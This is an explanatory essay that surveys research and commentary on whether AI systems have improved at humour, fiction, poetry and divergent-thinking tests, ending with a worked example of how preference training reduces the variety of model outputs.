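In 2026 the comedian Garrett Millerick had a company build an AI double from 15 years of stand-up material to perform in an Edinburgh show. Millerick writes in *Could AI replace me?* (Millerick, 2026) that the double can perform stand-up and is "terrifyingly good". By Millerick's account, comics, agents and producers who saw it were first amazed and then alarmed. Millerick also says AI is already part of the business, with acts and producers quietly trying out ideas on Claude.

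That verdict is much more favourable than "cruise ship comedy", but it is the opinion of one comedian who had paid for the double and had a show to sell. Millerick was still writing the human half of the show, so the verdict was based on demonstrations to colleagues. These are a poor test of timing, since strangers may laugh late or not at all. If an audience does laugh, it may be at the idea of a comedian hiring a machine as a replacement.

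The article includes a sample of the double's writing, in which it hopes to "outsource my personality to a server in Reykjavik". This is more specific than the scarecrow joke and sounds like a working comedian's line. But a reader can't tell how many attempts it took, and GPT-3.5 could already produce a good line when given 50 examples to follow.

### How fast have they improved?

The New Yorker test gives the clearest series of results, because Hessel and colleagues gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions in the same form. Accuracy at matching captions to cartoons rose by 6.6 points from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and by 20.7 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Accuracy at picking readers' favourite captions rose by 0.5 points and then by 17.7. On this second task, GPT-4 closed 63 per cent of the remaining gap with people, whereas extrapolating from the 0.5-point gain would have suggested that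 closing the gap would take more than 50 further models.

Extrapolating from the second step would have predicted that the next model would score well above people, but there is no sign that it did. The closest comparison is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, which Vural and colleagues also tested on written descriptions. It scored 74 per cent on matching and 64.7 on ranking, while GPT-4 without worked examples had scored 81.9 and 66.2. The two teams used different prompts and selections of cartoons, so we can't conclude from these figures that progress stopped. The human scores aren't comparable either. People scored 94 per cent on matching in the first study, where two of the three people tested were members of the research team, and 53 per cent in the second.

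None of these studies provides a similar series for writing jokes. *A Confederacy of Models* (2023) comes closest, with humour scores for stories by twelve models. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT scored 3.3 and the best model 6.5, but all twelve were available at about the same time, and each score comes from only ten ratings. *HumorRank* includes models of different ages, and GPT-5 would beat the older Llama 3.3 about 95 per cent of the time on the varied prompts. Llama 3.3 was also the judge, so this is good evidence of improvement only if its judgements are reliable.

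AI jokes have very probably become funnier since 2022, but nobody can derive a yearly rate from these results. Comparing models with people across studies would even suggest a decline, since ChatGPT beat most of the human writers in 2023 and three better models fell short of average ones in 2025. But the human writers in 2023 were paid by the questionnaire, while those in 2025 were hobbyists competing for votes in another language. Gorenz and Schwarz suggested tracking successive models over time. A researcher could easily start by giving their nine prompts to a current model, mixing its answers with ChatGPT's from 2023, and asking 200 people to rate them all blind.

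## Has AI fiction and poetry improved as much as early samples promised?

Anyone who followed AI poetry from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had good reason to expect excellent poems soon. By Gwern's count, the largest GPT-2 wrote one poem worth showing in every 50 to 100, and GPT-3 wrote one in about five. Another improvement of the same proportion would have been more than enough to make every poem worth showing. In May 2022, Carmine Starnino asked what kind of poem would finally convince people that AI had won, in an article for the magazine The Walrus called *Robots Are Writing Poetry, and Many People Can't Tell the Difference*.

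According to a post on the blog New Savanna (2026), GPT-3's ability came as a surprise because OpenAI was making its models larger to see what would happen, and nobody had explicitly predicted how well each one would perform. Readers of the early samples therefore had little evidence that another jump would follow, apart from the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

### The case that writing has stalled

Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training, began a textbook on the subject in 2024 and feared that AI would make it obsolete before it was published. In Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook*, Lambert reports that he was more confident in the finished book in 2026 than he had been at the start, because language models had improved so little at explanatory prose. They can get a sentence right, but whole chapters are muddled, with confusing wording and occasional conceptual errors. Models wrote well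 under 1 per cent of the book.

The same models were excellent at checking the book. GPT-5.5 Pro found small typos throughout a near-final draft of 200 to 300 pages, and Claude made useful suggestions as an editor. Lambert recommends an article by Jasmine Sun on why language models edit well but write badly.

Lambert's explanation is that models are good at handling one sentence, equation or figure at a time, but don't go back and fit the pieces together, so small errors build up. Models had the same problem in mathematics and code until reinforcement learning on checkable tasks greatly reduced it. Writing prose isn't a checkable task, and Lambert thinks good training data for it is scarce. Developers are also refining models more as tools for work than as conversational partners, which may be making the models' writing less inspiring. Lambert expects the best textbooks to depend heavily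 on human authors for another two to five years, and creative writing to do so for longer.

Other users have noticed a similar gap. The critic Henry Oliver tried GPT-4.5 for *Will AI have a taste all of its own?* in The Common Reader and thought its writing had improved, but not by enough given how good it was at other things. A tester for the technology publication Every praised how GPT-5.6 Sol used style guides and samples, but wondered whether AI prose had plateaued.

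These are the impressions of a few demanding readers, and Lambert's are about non-fiction. Lambert also concluded from them that models which can't organise established knowledge will struggle to solve grand scientific problems. The Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI published in September 2026 suggests that, at least in mathematics, AI can solve such problems before it can write a good chapter.

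Gwern makes a similar observation in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* but explains it differently. Gwern's GPT-3 fiction samples from June 2020 still read well, even though GPT-4 is far better than GPT-3 at programming. Gwern blames post-training, which makes chatbots bland and hides what the underlying models can do. A dull story from a chatbot therefore gives only a lower limit on the model's ability.

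Lambert and Gwern agree that chatbots write badly, but their explanations lead to different forecasts. If good prose is hard to train for, progress should stay slow until somebody finds a better training signal. If post-training is suppressing a model's ability to write well, different training could suddenly improve the writing without a more capable model. Gwern speculated that this might happen when somebody released a new downloadable base model, perhaps with a better sampling method.

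### Passages of a few hundred words

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested something close to Gwern's idea. They chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and asked for passages of up to 450 words in each author's style. The human passages came from 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes, who earned $75 a passage and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

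The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further on a narrower set of examples. They bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, cut them into extracts of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. For each author, they trained a separate copy of the model to turn such descriptions back into that author's prose. The training extracts did not include the passages that the competitors had to imitate.

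The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages in pairs, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The table gives the approximate probability that a reader chose the AI passage:

| | Writers: closer to the author's style | Writers: better written | General readers: closer to the author's style | General readers: better written |
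|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The figures for the prompted models come from converting the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues published, which sound much more dramatic. For writing quality, the writers' odds ratio was 0.13, and the paper describes this as roughly an eightfold preference for the human passages. But if p is the probability that a reader picks the AI passage, the ratio compares the odds of an AI win with the odds of a human win:

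OR = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

The writers had to choose one of the two passages, so this calculation counts the same preference twice. An odds ratio of 0.13 means that p is about 27 per cent. The writers still clearly preferred the human passages to those from the prompted models, by almost three to one.

Fine-tuning reversed that verdict without a newer model. The first row of the table averages three models and 50 authors, while the second covers one model and 30 authors, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. But fine-tuning improved the AI's results for writing quality for 24 of those 30 authors. It also removed many of the habits that make AI prose recognisable. The detector Pangram classified 97 per cent of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones.

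This is good evidence for Gwern's view that a chatbot's usual prose understates what the model can do. However, the writers' preference for the fine-tuned passages was modest, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 52 to 63 per cent for writing quality, and there were only 30 of these passages, one for each author. The task also suited the fine-tuned models, because each had trained on an author's complete works, while the human competitors had 20 extracts and were imitating someone else's voice. It helped the models too that the instructions spelled out what should happen, so nobody had to invent a plot.

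Models trained for the task can now write sentences and short passages to a professional standard. It is much less clear how quickly ordinary chatbots are approaching that standard. General readers already slightly preferred the prompted models' prose, and Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. According to Sina's *Claude Opus 5.5 vs GPT 6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both advertised large improvements in writing when they released GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. But we can't tell from a company's announcement how much of the gap with trained writers has closed.

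### Whole short stories

A model that can imitate Atwood for a page may still be unable to end a story well. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) compared 48 complete stories averaging 1,400 words. Professionals had written 12 of them, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had each written 12 more from the same plots. The researchers worked with eight writing experts to design 14 yes-or-no tests based on the Torrance Tests, a long-established measure of creative thinking. Ten other experts then applied these tests, with three experts judging each story.

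The professionals' stories passed 84.7 per cent of the tests, or about 12 out of 14. Claude's passed 30 per cent, or about four, and ChatGPT's passed 9 per cent, or about one. GPT-4 did better than Claude on originality but worse on everything else. The experts often disagreed about individual tests, but their total scores for each story agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69. Three language models also applied the tests, but their results had almost no correlation with the experts' judgements.

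The team recruited experts partly because, in earlier research, untrained readers did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's writing from a person's. That finding is also a reason to be cautious about early impressions of GPT-3, because readers who saw no difference between its stories and human ones couldn't tell how much the models still had to improve, or notice later when they did.

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, compared newer models with people on a far larger scale. They took 10,272 stories from published anthologies and had a version of Gemini work out a writing prompt from each one. They then gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the human originals, this made 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words. Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the five models writing the stories, then answered 304 questions about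 each story, such as how often it jumps in time. Some of the largest differences were these:

| | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices bring about the ending | 69% | 46% |
| Emotion appears as physical sensation | 81% | 38% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
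| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

None of these habits is enough to identify an AI story. If a story is equally likely to be by a person or a machine, a narrator who explains the theme raises the probability that a machine wrote it to only 60 per cent. A reader would therefore learn very little about how GPT-5.4 writes from one of its moralising stories.

The features distinguish AI stories from human ones much better together than individually. Russell and colleagues trained a classifier on 257 features of plot, character, time and other aspects of the stories, excluding style. It scored 93.2 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising human and AI stories. This measure is more useful here than plain accuracy because five in six stories came from a model, so a program that always answered "AI" would have been right 83 per cent of the time.

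The researchers also had Gemini edit 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and needless explanation. The classifier's score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9, because the edits improved the sentences but left the plots unchanged. This limits what we can learn about whole stories from the fine-tuning experiment, which used 450-word passages with the events already decided. Training on an author's books might also teach a model to build a plot as the author would, but the experiment couldn't test that.

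404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* goes further than the evidence. Russell and colleagues measured how AI stories differ from human ones, and a story can be excellent even if it is told in order, has no subplots and has a clear moral. They also compared the AI stories with human stories that had been selected for an anthology. Each prompt was a summary of a finished story, so it probably left out many of the complications that the AI versions lacked. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), an audit of the method, adds that StoryScope's questions about perspective don't fully capture what literary theorists mean by narrative voice.

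AI short stories have probably improved since 2023, if only because models can now write much longer ones. But the two studies measured different things, so we can't use them to calculate a rate of improvement. Experts could estimate that rate by applying the 14 tests from 2023 to stories by current models. Without that, the safest conclusion is that a default AI story in 2026 was still easy to tell from a published one, mainly because it was too tidy.

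### Scripts

Ma, Huang and Lin (2025), in *DramaBench*, gave eight models the first half of each of 1,103 short drama scripts and asked them to write the rest. A language model, Qwen3-Max, then labelled the results. It decided, for example, whether each event advanced the plot, whether each line of dialogue suited the speaker, and whether the new scenes contradicted facts from the first half. If a character had a broken leg, she shouldn't be running. The rate of contradictions was

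facts contradicted / (facts contradicted + facts respected)

GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, 2.0 per cent, and GLM-4.6 the highest, 5.3 per cent. All eight models used the screenplay format correctly. On average, about 1 per cent of lines were out of character, and a main character's emotions changed in about 90 per cent of the continuations.

*I Can't Believe LLMs Still Can't Write Drama* presents the same experiment as evidence of "systematic and surprising failures". It reports that 17.6 per cent of scripts contained at least one contradiction, and that no model was best at everything. The title overstates these results. All 8,824 continuations came from models, so the experiment can't show whether professional writers would have made fewer mistakes.

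The praise for the models is no more reliable. Qwen3-Max was one of the eight contestants, and its own labels ranked it first for emotional change. GPT-5.2 came first for plot, character and logic, but when people checked a sample of the labels, their judgements on plot and character barely correlated with Qwen3-Max's. Only GPT-5.2's lead in logic rests on labels that people broadly agreed with.

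The scoring also favoured one kind of drama. A character who looked out of a window or lit a cigarette lowered the plot score, and a conflict scored two points if it got worse and none if it ended. This makes sense for a short serial that has to bring viewers back, but many good films would score badly. The second halves of the original scripts averaged about 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, so DramaBench tests whether a model can write the next page or so. It also can't show how fast models have improved, because all eight came out at around the same time.

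### Books

Small errors add up over a long text, as in janus's example of a 100-step task. If a feature-length script had 100 facts to respect, a model that contradicted 2 per cent of them would finish without a contradiction about 13 per cent of the time, and one that contradicted 5.3 per cent would manage that less than once in 200 attempts. A novel has many more facts, though an author can reread and correct a draft, and so can a model if somebody sets it up to.

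Progress since 2020 is easiest to see in length. GPT-3 could process only about 1,500 words at a time, so by the third chapter of a story it could no longer use the first. For *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026), researchers obtained four-chapter stories that averaged 6,500 to 9,400 words, depending on the model, which is still less than a tenth of a 100,000-word novel. They had to ask for one chapter at a time, and they dropped some models that kept breaking off, repeating themselves or switching to another language.

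Keeping a long text coherent and writing good prose are also separate problems. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) argues that better memory and planning can keep a long plot coherent but still leave the prose sounding like an AI assistant's. It proposes training models on human novels along with summaries at several levels, from the whole book down to single scenes, so that a model learns to turn a plan into prose that resembles published fiction. This would combine the approach that worked for 450-word passages with the planning a book needs.

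People are already producing novels with AI. Russell and colleagues report that the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, in March 2026 after an estimate that AI had generated about 78 per cent of it. They also report that Pangram flagged nearly 20 per cent of a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon as largely AI-generated, a figure that had risen by 41 per cent in a year. These figures measure how much AI fiction people are publishing, not its quality or how much planning, choosing and rewriting a person did. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of people who generate stories for themselves, suggests that limits on length and the sameness of the results may stop AI from displacing conventional novels for now.

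AI has therefore gone from being unable to write a book to being able to write one with a lot of help. This ability has improved more than the quality of chatbot prose over the same period, but from a much lower starting point. Lambert's muddled chapters suggest that in 2026 it still depended heavily on that help.

### Altman's forecast for poetry

In March 2025, Altman called an unreleased OpenAI model "really good" at creative writing, based on a short story about AI and grief that divided readers, as The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing* reported. He made a forecast that is easier to examine when the economist Tyler Cowen asked him how good GPT-6 would be at poetry, in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, published in November 2025.

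Cowen guessed that within a year OpenAI would have a model that could match the median poem by Pablo Neruda, the Chilean Nobel laureate, but not his best. Altman wouldn't say whether it would take GPT-6 or GPT-7, but expected a poem that Cowen would accept as "a real poet's okay poem". Cowen thought AI poetry would reach 8.8 on a scale from 1 to 10 within a few years and might never reach 10. Altman thought it would reach 10 and that Cowen wouldn't care, because people value a great poem partly for the person who wrote it.

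Cowen doubted the 10 because of how developers train models on tasks that have no right answer. They often use a rubric, a list of criteria for marking an output. A model trained this way learns to satisfy the criteria, and Cowen expected this to produce very good poems. But a great poem may succeed for reasons that no rubric includes, so more training on rubrics could make a model less likely to write one.

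Altman replied that it might be enough to recognise a 10, even if nobody at OpenAI could write one. In principle a model could then write a huge number of poems and learn from the best. But the judge choosing them would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose one poem in 10,000 is great, a model writes 50,000, and the judge accepts every great poem along with 1 per cent of the others. The judge will accept about five great poems and 500 others, so about 99 per cent of the poems the model learns from won't be great.

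Cowen also pointed out that people decide together which poems are great, over time and by a rather mysterious process. Henry Oliver added in The Common Reader's *How long until AI writes a great poem?* that later poets help to decide, along with critics and ordinary readers, because they show which earlier poems matter by building on them. A company could hire critics and survey readers before releasing a model, but it can't consult future poets.

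The first GPT-6 models came out in September 2026, and early comments do little to settle either forecast. OpenAI quoted a customer who praised GPT-6 Astra for clearer and more concise reports. Sudowrite, which sells AI tools to novelists, called Astra's prose "a bit more human than prior GPTs" in its announcement *New AI Model* (2026). The company hoped for better continuity between chapters but said it still had a lot to learn about how Astra handled long fiction. Neither comment mentioned poems.

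At a live recording of the podcast Wisdom of Crowds, Cowen said that AI can already match the median Neruda poem. By that account his forecast has come true, but he judged it himself. A blind test would be easy to arrange. Readers who know poetry well but don't know Neruda's work by heart could compare some of his middling poems with randomly selected poems by GPT-6.

### What better prompting can do

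Gwern's objection would also apply to random selections, because most people ask for a poem in the least effective way. Lambert accepts this point. When Lambert asked Claude Fable 5 for a great poem about a goldfish, Claude made a minimal plan and wrote the poem without drafting or revising it. Lambert thinks that longer instructions, more computation and comments from other models would improve the results, but not transform them.

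Gwern has spent years trying to find out how much AI writing can improve. *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, Gwern's 2025 overview, describes asking a model to brainstorm many versions of a piece, rank them and develop the best. Another method is to ask a model to suggest edits to good writing. The edits usually make the writing sound more like a chatbot, so Gwern uses them as "anti-examples" of what to avoid. Gwern concluded that models had "finally" become good enough for a person to select good work from their output, and that large models were probably worth their extra cost.

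*Human Perception at a Red Light* describes a more detailed experiment from March 2026. Gwern disliked a new poem by K. A. Hays about a driver who watches a child playing a street piano. GPT-5.4 Pro agreed that the poem was weak and explained how to fix it, so Gwern had it brainstorm ten rewrites aiming at different effects, revise each one repeatedly, rate them from one to five stars and keep the best three. The model chose a sonnet, an alliterative poem, and a "split-screen" poem that alternates between a car's computer and its driver. Gwern then collected criticism from Kimi, Claude and Gemini, and had GPT-5.4 Pro revise all three poems again.

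The split-screen poem was the best of the three rewrites. One couplet contrasts the flat line "Pedestrian vector plotted" with a grackle, a kind of blackbird, that "flexes black along the wire". Gwern preferred the final version to Hays's original, but called all three rewrites "good, but not memorable". The poem's ending was too neat, and Kimi suggested a better one, in which the car's computer recommends driving on and the driver's reply breaks off after "I". Gwern concluded that strict forms and repeated criticism raise the minimum quality of AI poetry but not the maximum.

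"Good, but not memorable" is close to "a real poet's okay poem", so by Gwern's judgement a model may have met Altman's forecast about six months before GPT-6 came out. This was one reader's opinion, though, and the comparison was with a poem Gwern had chosen because it seemed weak. Achieving that result also took several rounds of instructions and four different models.

Gwern thinks the rewrites lacked material from outside the original poem. For earlier, better AI poems, Gwern had first built up collections of words, images and ideas for the models to draw on. Unexpected subjects, such as medieval bestiaries or patents for thermal imaging, can push a model away from its usual choices. If a memorable poem requires this kind of preparation, chatbots' default poems understate what the models can do, as Gwern argues. But some of the difference in quality comes from Gwern, who has to know which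 material to supply.

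## Do newer models have more original ideas, and what does training do to variety?

Psychologists have long tested how well people can get away from their usual ideas, which is what Gwern tried to make models do. Researchers now give two of these tests to language models. A computer can score both, so researchers can compare far more outputs than human readers could judge.

In the Alternative Uses Task, the test-taker lists unusual uses for an everyday object. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brick, for which building a house is an ordinary answer and using it as a paperweight is a better one. Human raters or a scoring program then score each use for originality.

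The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers worked out from the company the word keeps in a huge body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts have vectors pointing in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. The score for n words is 100 times the average distance over all the pairs:

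Score = 100 × [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σᵢ<ⱼ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ))

If the only words are cat, dog and violin, and cat and dog have a similarity of 0.8 while the other two pairs have 0.1 each, the average similarity is 0.33 and the score is 67. Replacing "dog" with "tax", which might have a similarity of 0.05 to each of the other words, raises the score to 93. Many researchers score only the first seven valid words, as *DiffSampling* (2025) does, which gives 21 pairs. Zhuo and colleagues use all ten words and 45 pairs.

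A program that picks nouns at random from a dictionary has no ideas, but most of its words will be unrelated, and the word test rewards that. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, use such a program as a comparison and point out that the test mainly captures novelty and leaves out the other half of creativity, which is quality. Even among people, divergent thinking has an average correlation of only 0.27 with other measures related to creativity, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation between people, according to a meta-analysis cited by Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*

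### Had scores peaked by 2025?

GPT-4 did very well in the first studies. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that it outscored 96 per cent of people on the word test. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, reported that it beat 151 people on both tests. Chen and Ding had placed GPT-3.5 just above the human average, so anyone extrapolating from it would have expected the next few models to score far above people.

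Two years later, in February and March 2025, Haase and colleagues gave both tests to 14 models, running the word test 100 times on each, and converted the scores into percentiles of human performance. On the word test the models averaged the 60th percentile. Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 and an early version of Grok scored at about the 82nd, but GPT-4o was at the 43rd and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at the 36th. In 2023 another researcher had put GPT-4 at the 83rd.

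Haase and colleagues describe this as GPT-4 getting worse, but GPT-4o is a different model with a similar name. OpenAI's later and larger GPT-4.5 was back at the 75th percentile. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) also found that GPT-4-turbo scored below GPT-4, the model it was meant to succeed. So scores on the word test have neither risen nor fallen steadily with each release.

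The uses task gave a milder result. All 14 models beat the average person, with means between the 66th and 78th percentiles. GPT-4 averaged 3.22 for originality on five objects in March 2023, and the comparable figure in 2025 was 3.67. With so few objects, the rise narrowly missed statistical significance. Only 3 of the models' 1,061 responses reached the level of the top tenth of human responses.

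The wording of the request mattered a great deal for some models. Haase and colleagues gave the word test with two prompts that differed only in whether they named the test. Claude 3.5 averaged the 49th percentile without the name and the 78th with it, a bigger gap than many between successive models. GPT-4o gained only about six points from the name, so this change can't explain its poor result, but the 2023 researcher's prompt may have differed in other ways.

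Luck mattered too. GPT-4o beat the average person in 33 of its 100 runs, so someone who tried it once would have had a one in three chance of concluding that it was more creative than the average person. Two people who each tried it once would have disagreed 44 per cent of the time.

### The same average, with much less spread

A far larger comparison shows how models can do well on average and still seem unoriginal. For *A large-scale comparison of divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), Dawei Wang, Difang Huang and colleagues gave the word test to 9,198 people and collected 215,542 answers from language models. Wang and co-author Haipeng Shen explain in HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026) that both groups averaged about 79, with people slightly ahead. Human scores ranged from about 35 to 95, but the models' scores ranged only from 70 to 85.

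Models rarely reach the top ranks because their scores vary so little. Zhuo and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.6 points among 26,585 people, and Haase and colleagues found 2.9 for GPT-4o. If people and GPT-4o both averaged 79 and their scores followed bell curves, about one person in 21 would score above 90, but fewer than one in 10,000 of GPT-4o's answers would. Real scores aren't perfect bell curves, but the calculation shows why taking the best of ten outputs, which helps so much with pictures, would do little here.

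The models also repeated words more than people did. In random samples of 1,000 words from each group, Wang and colleagues counted 577 different words from people and 181 from models. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) summarises results from Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90 per cent of one set of model answers. The scoring formula doesn't detect this repetition because it scores each list separately, and a single list containing "ocean" can look imaginative.

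Simple remedies didn't work well. Telling a model to answer as a genius didn't reliably raise scores, according to a December 2025 summary by the Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science in Beijing, where Huang works. Raising the temperature made answers more novel up to a point, but beyond that they became nonsense.

Larger models might still have more ideas. Zhuo and colleagues gave the word test to 35 models ranging from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, 700 times each. Scores rose with size, but the gains shrank. Their fitted curve peaks at around 100 billion parameters and then falls, but the fall is doubtful because the kind of curve they chose has to turn down somewhere, and they had to estimate the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The flattening is better supported. It also appeared when the same models wrote plot summaries for 250 real films, although some models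 may have read about those films in training.

A flat score is weaker evidence of stalled ability than it seems. The people Zhuo and colleagues tested averaged 81, and words with nothing in common score about 100, so no one can score double the human average. A model could become much better at having useful ideas without scoring any higher.

### Are different companies' models converging?

Haase and Wang compared models with people, while Patel and colleagues at Duke University studied whether models are becoming more like one another. They tested 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models did the uses task with ten objects and answered 100 open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat, a collection of things that people have really asked chatbots, from brainstorming to creative writing.

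Each model answered each prompt once. A separate program turned every answer into a vector, much as the word test does with single words, so that answers with similar meanings pointed in similar directions. For models i and j and prompt p, the distance between the answers was

dᵢⱼ,ₚ = 1 − cos(xᵢ,ₚ, xⱼ,ₚ)

and the researchers averaged this over all the prompts. They compared only models from different companies, since two versions of Claude would resemble each other anyway. They also compared models only with others from about the same time, by sorting the 27 months in which models came out into nine consecutive groups of three.

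On the uses task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the everyday prompts it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, and mostly from 2025 onwards. Some companies release many more models than others, so Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time using one randomly chosen model per company in each group. The trend was downward every time for both sets of prompts.

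The fall on the uses task is striking because the task asks for ideas that nobody else would have. But the measurement's most important limit is that one answer per prompt can't separate variety between models from variety within each model. Suppose one company's model always suggests using a brick as a paperweight and another's always suggests a doorstop. Their answers would always be far apart, even though each model has only one idea. If both models instead chose evenly among the same ten ideas, a single answer from each would also usually differ. Patel and colleagues can therefore show that answers from different companies' models have moved closer together, but not whether each model has become more repetitive. They acknowledge that they would learn more from several answers to each prompt.

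The researchers also turned each model's whole list of uses into one vector. A long list of uses for a brick is mainly about bricks, so if newer models write longer lists, or lay them out in the same way, the distance could shrink even if the ideas stayed as varied. Patel and colleagues leave checks on length and layout to future work. Some developers may also have trained their models on other models' outputs, which would make the answers more alike for reasons that have little to do with creativity. Because few models came out in 2023, the early groups cover more calendar time than the later ones, so it is hard to turn the trend into a rate per year.

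Patel and colleagues conclude that models are becoming less creative, but their numbers don't establish this, because the similarity between models' answers doesn't measure how good any one answer is. If four models proposed four different mediocre uses for a brick in 2023 and the same clever one in 2026, the distance between their answers would fall to zero, even though every user would have a better answer.

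AI help can make individual stories more creative while reducing the variety among them. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser let some writers draw on ideas from an AI while others worked alone. Readers judged the AI-assisted stories more creative and better written, but those stories were also more like one another. A writer could not have noticed this similarity from their own story alone.

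Emily Wenger, who also worked on the Duke trend study, and Yoed Kenett gave three standard tests to 22 models and more than 100 people. The heise online article *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group* reports that the models' answers differed less from one another than the people's did. Asking a second chatbot for a fresh idea may therefore yield less novelty than asking a second person.

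### The river of time

The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues that introduced Infinity-Chat. They asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and disputed that the answers form two clusters. They had a language model label what each of 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them, a sculptor in 18.4, a pickpocket in 16.4 and a weaver in 13.6. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because 132 answers gave several metaphors to choose from. On this evidence, one metaphor dominates and many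 others are much less common.

The results are hardly more encouraging for a person who wants one metaphor. Of the 617 answers that made a single comparison, 85 per cent used a river. Two people who each received such an answer would both have got a river about 72 per cent of the time. But Schaeffer and colleagues also tested eleven other subjects, including love, food and the internet, and time, the example that made the "hivemind" famous, was among the least varied of the twelve. It was therefore an unrepresentative example, even if nobody chose it for that reason.

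Their second objection, about the choice of comparison, applies to any measurement of this kind. Jiang and colleagues counted two answers as very similar when their cosine similarity was above 0.8, and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. But a metaphor about time is more like another metaphor about time than like a recipe. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and found that between 20 and 32 per cent of those pairs were also above 0.8. The pairs in the original paper exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains, but much of the apparent convergence comes from answering the same question.

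Neither paper collected metaphors from people. "Time is a river" was a cliché long before computers existed, and a few hundred human answers would show how much of the models' repetition comes from human writing.

### How a small preference crowds out the rest

Some of the repetition probably comes from post-training. Engineers call the result mode collapse, meaning that a model mostly gives a few answers although it could give many others.

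When developers train a model on human preferences, they first collect comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to build a reward r(y), a score for how much people like answer y. They then adjust the model to earn a high reward without straying too far from the original. Let p(y) be the original model's probability of giving answer y and π(y) the new model's. Training tries to maximise

(average reward under π) − β × (distance of π from p)

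where the distance is a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number β sets the price of straying. A large β keeps the model close to its original habits, and a small one lets the reward dominate. The best possible solution is

π(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

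Suppose a model knows three jokes about coffee, all equally good, and raters have a mild weakness for the one they have heard before. They prefer it to either of the others 55 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which turned wins into ratings for joke-writing models, this corresponds to a difference in reward of 0.2. If β is 0.1, the familiar joke's probability is multiplied by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, before rescaling:

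| | Familiar joke | Second joke | Third joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Reward | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplier | 7.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability after training | 88% | 7% | 5% |

Two people who ask for a joke now get the same one 78 per cent of the time, up from 38 per cent. If β were 0.05, the model would tell the familiar joke 98 per cent of the time.

Raters comparing a random joke from the trained model with one from the original would prefer the trained model's about 52 per cent of the time. A developer who looks only at preference scores would see this tiny gain but not the large loss of variety. If several companies start from similar text and hire raters with similar tastes, training will also push their models towards the same joke, for the same reason.

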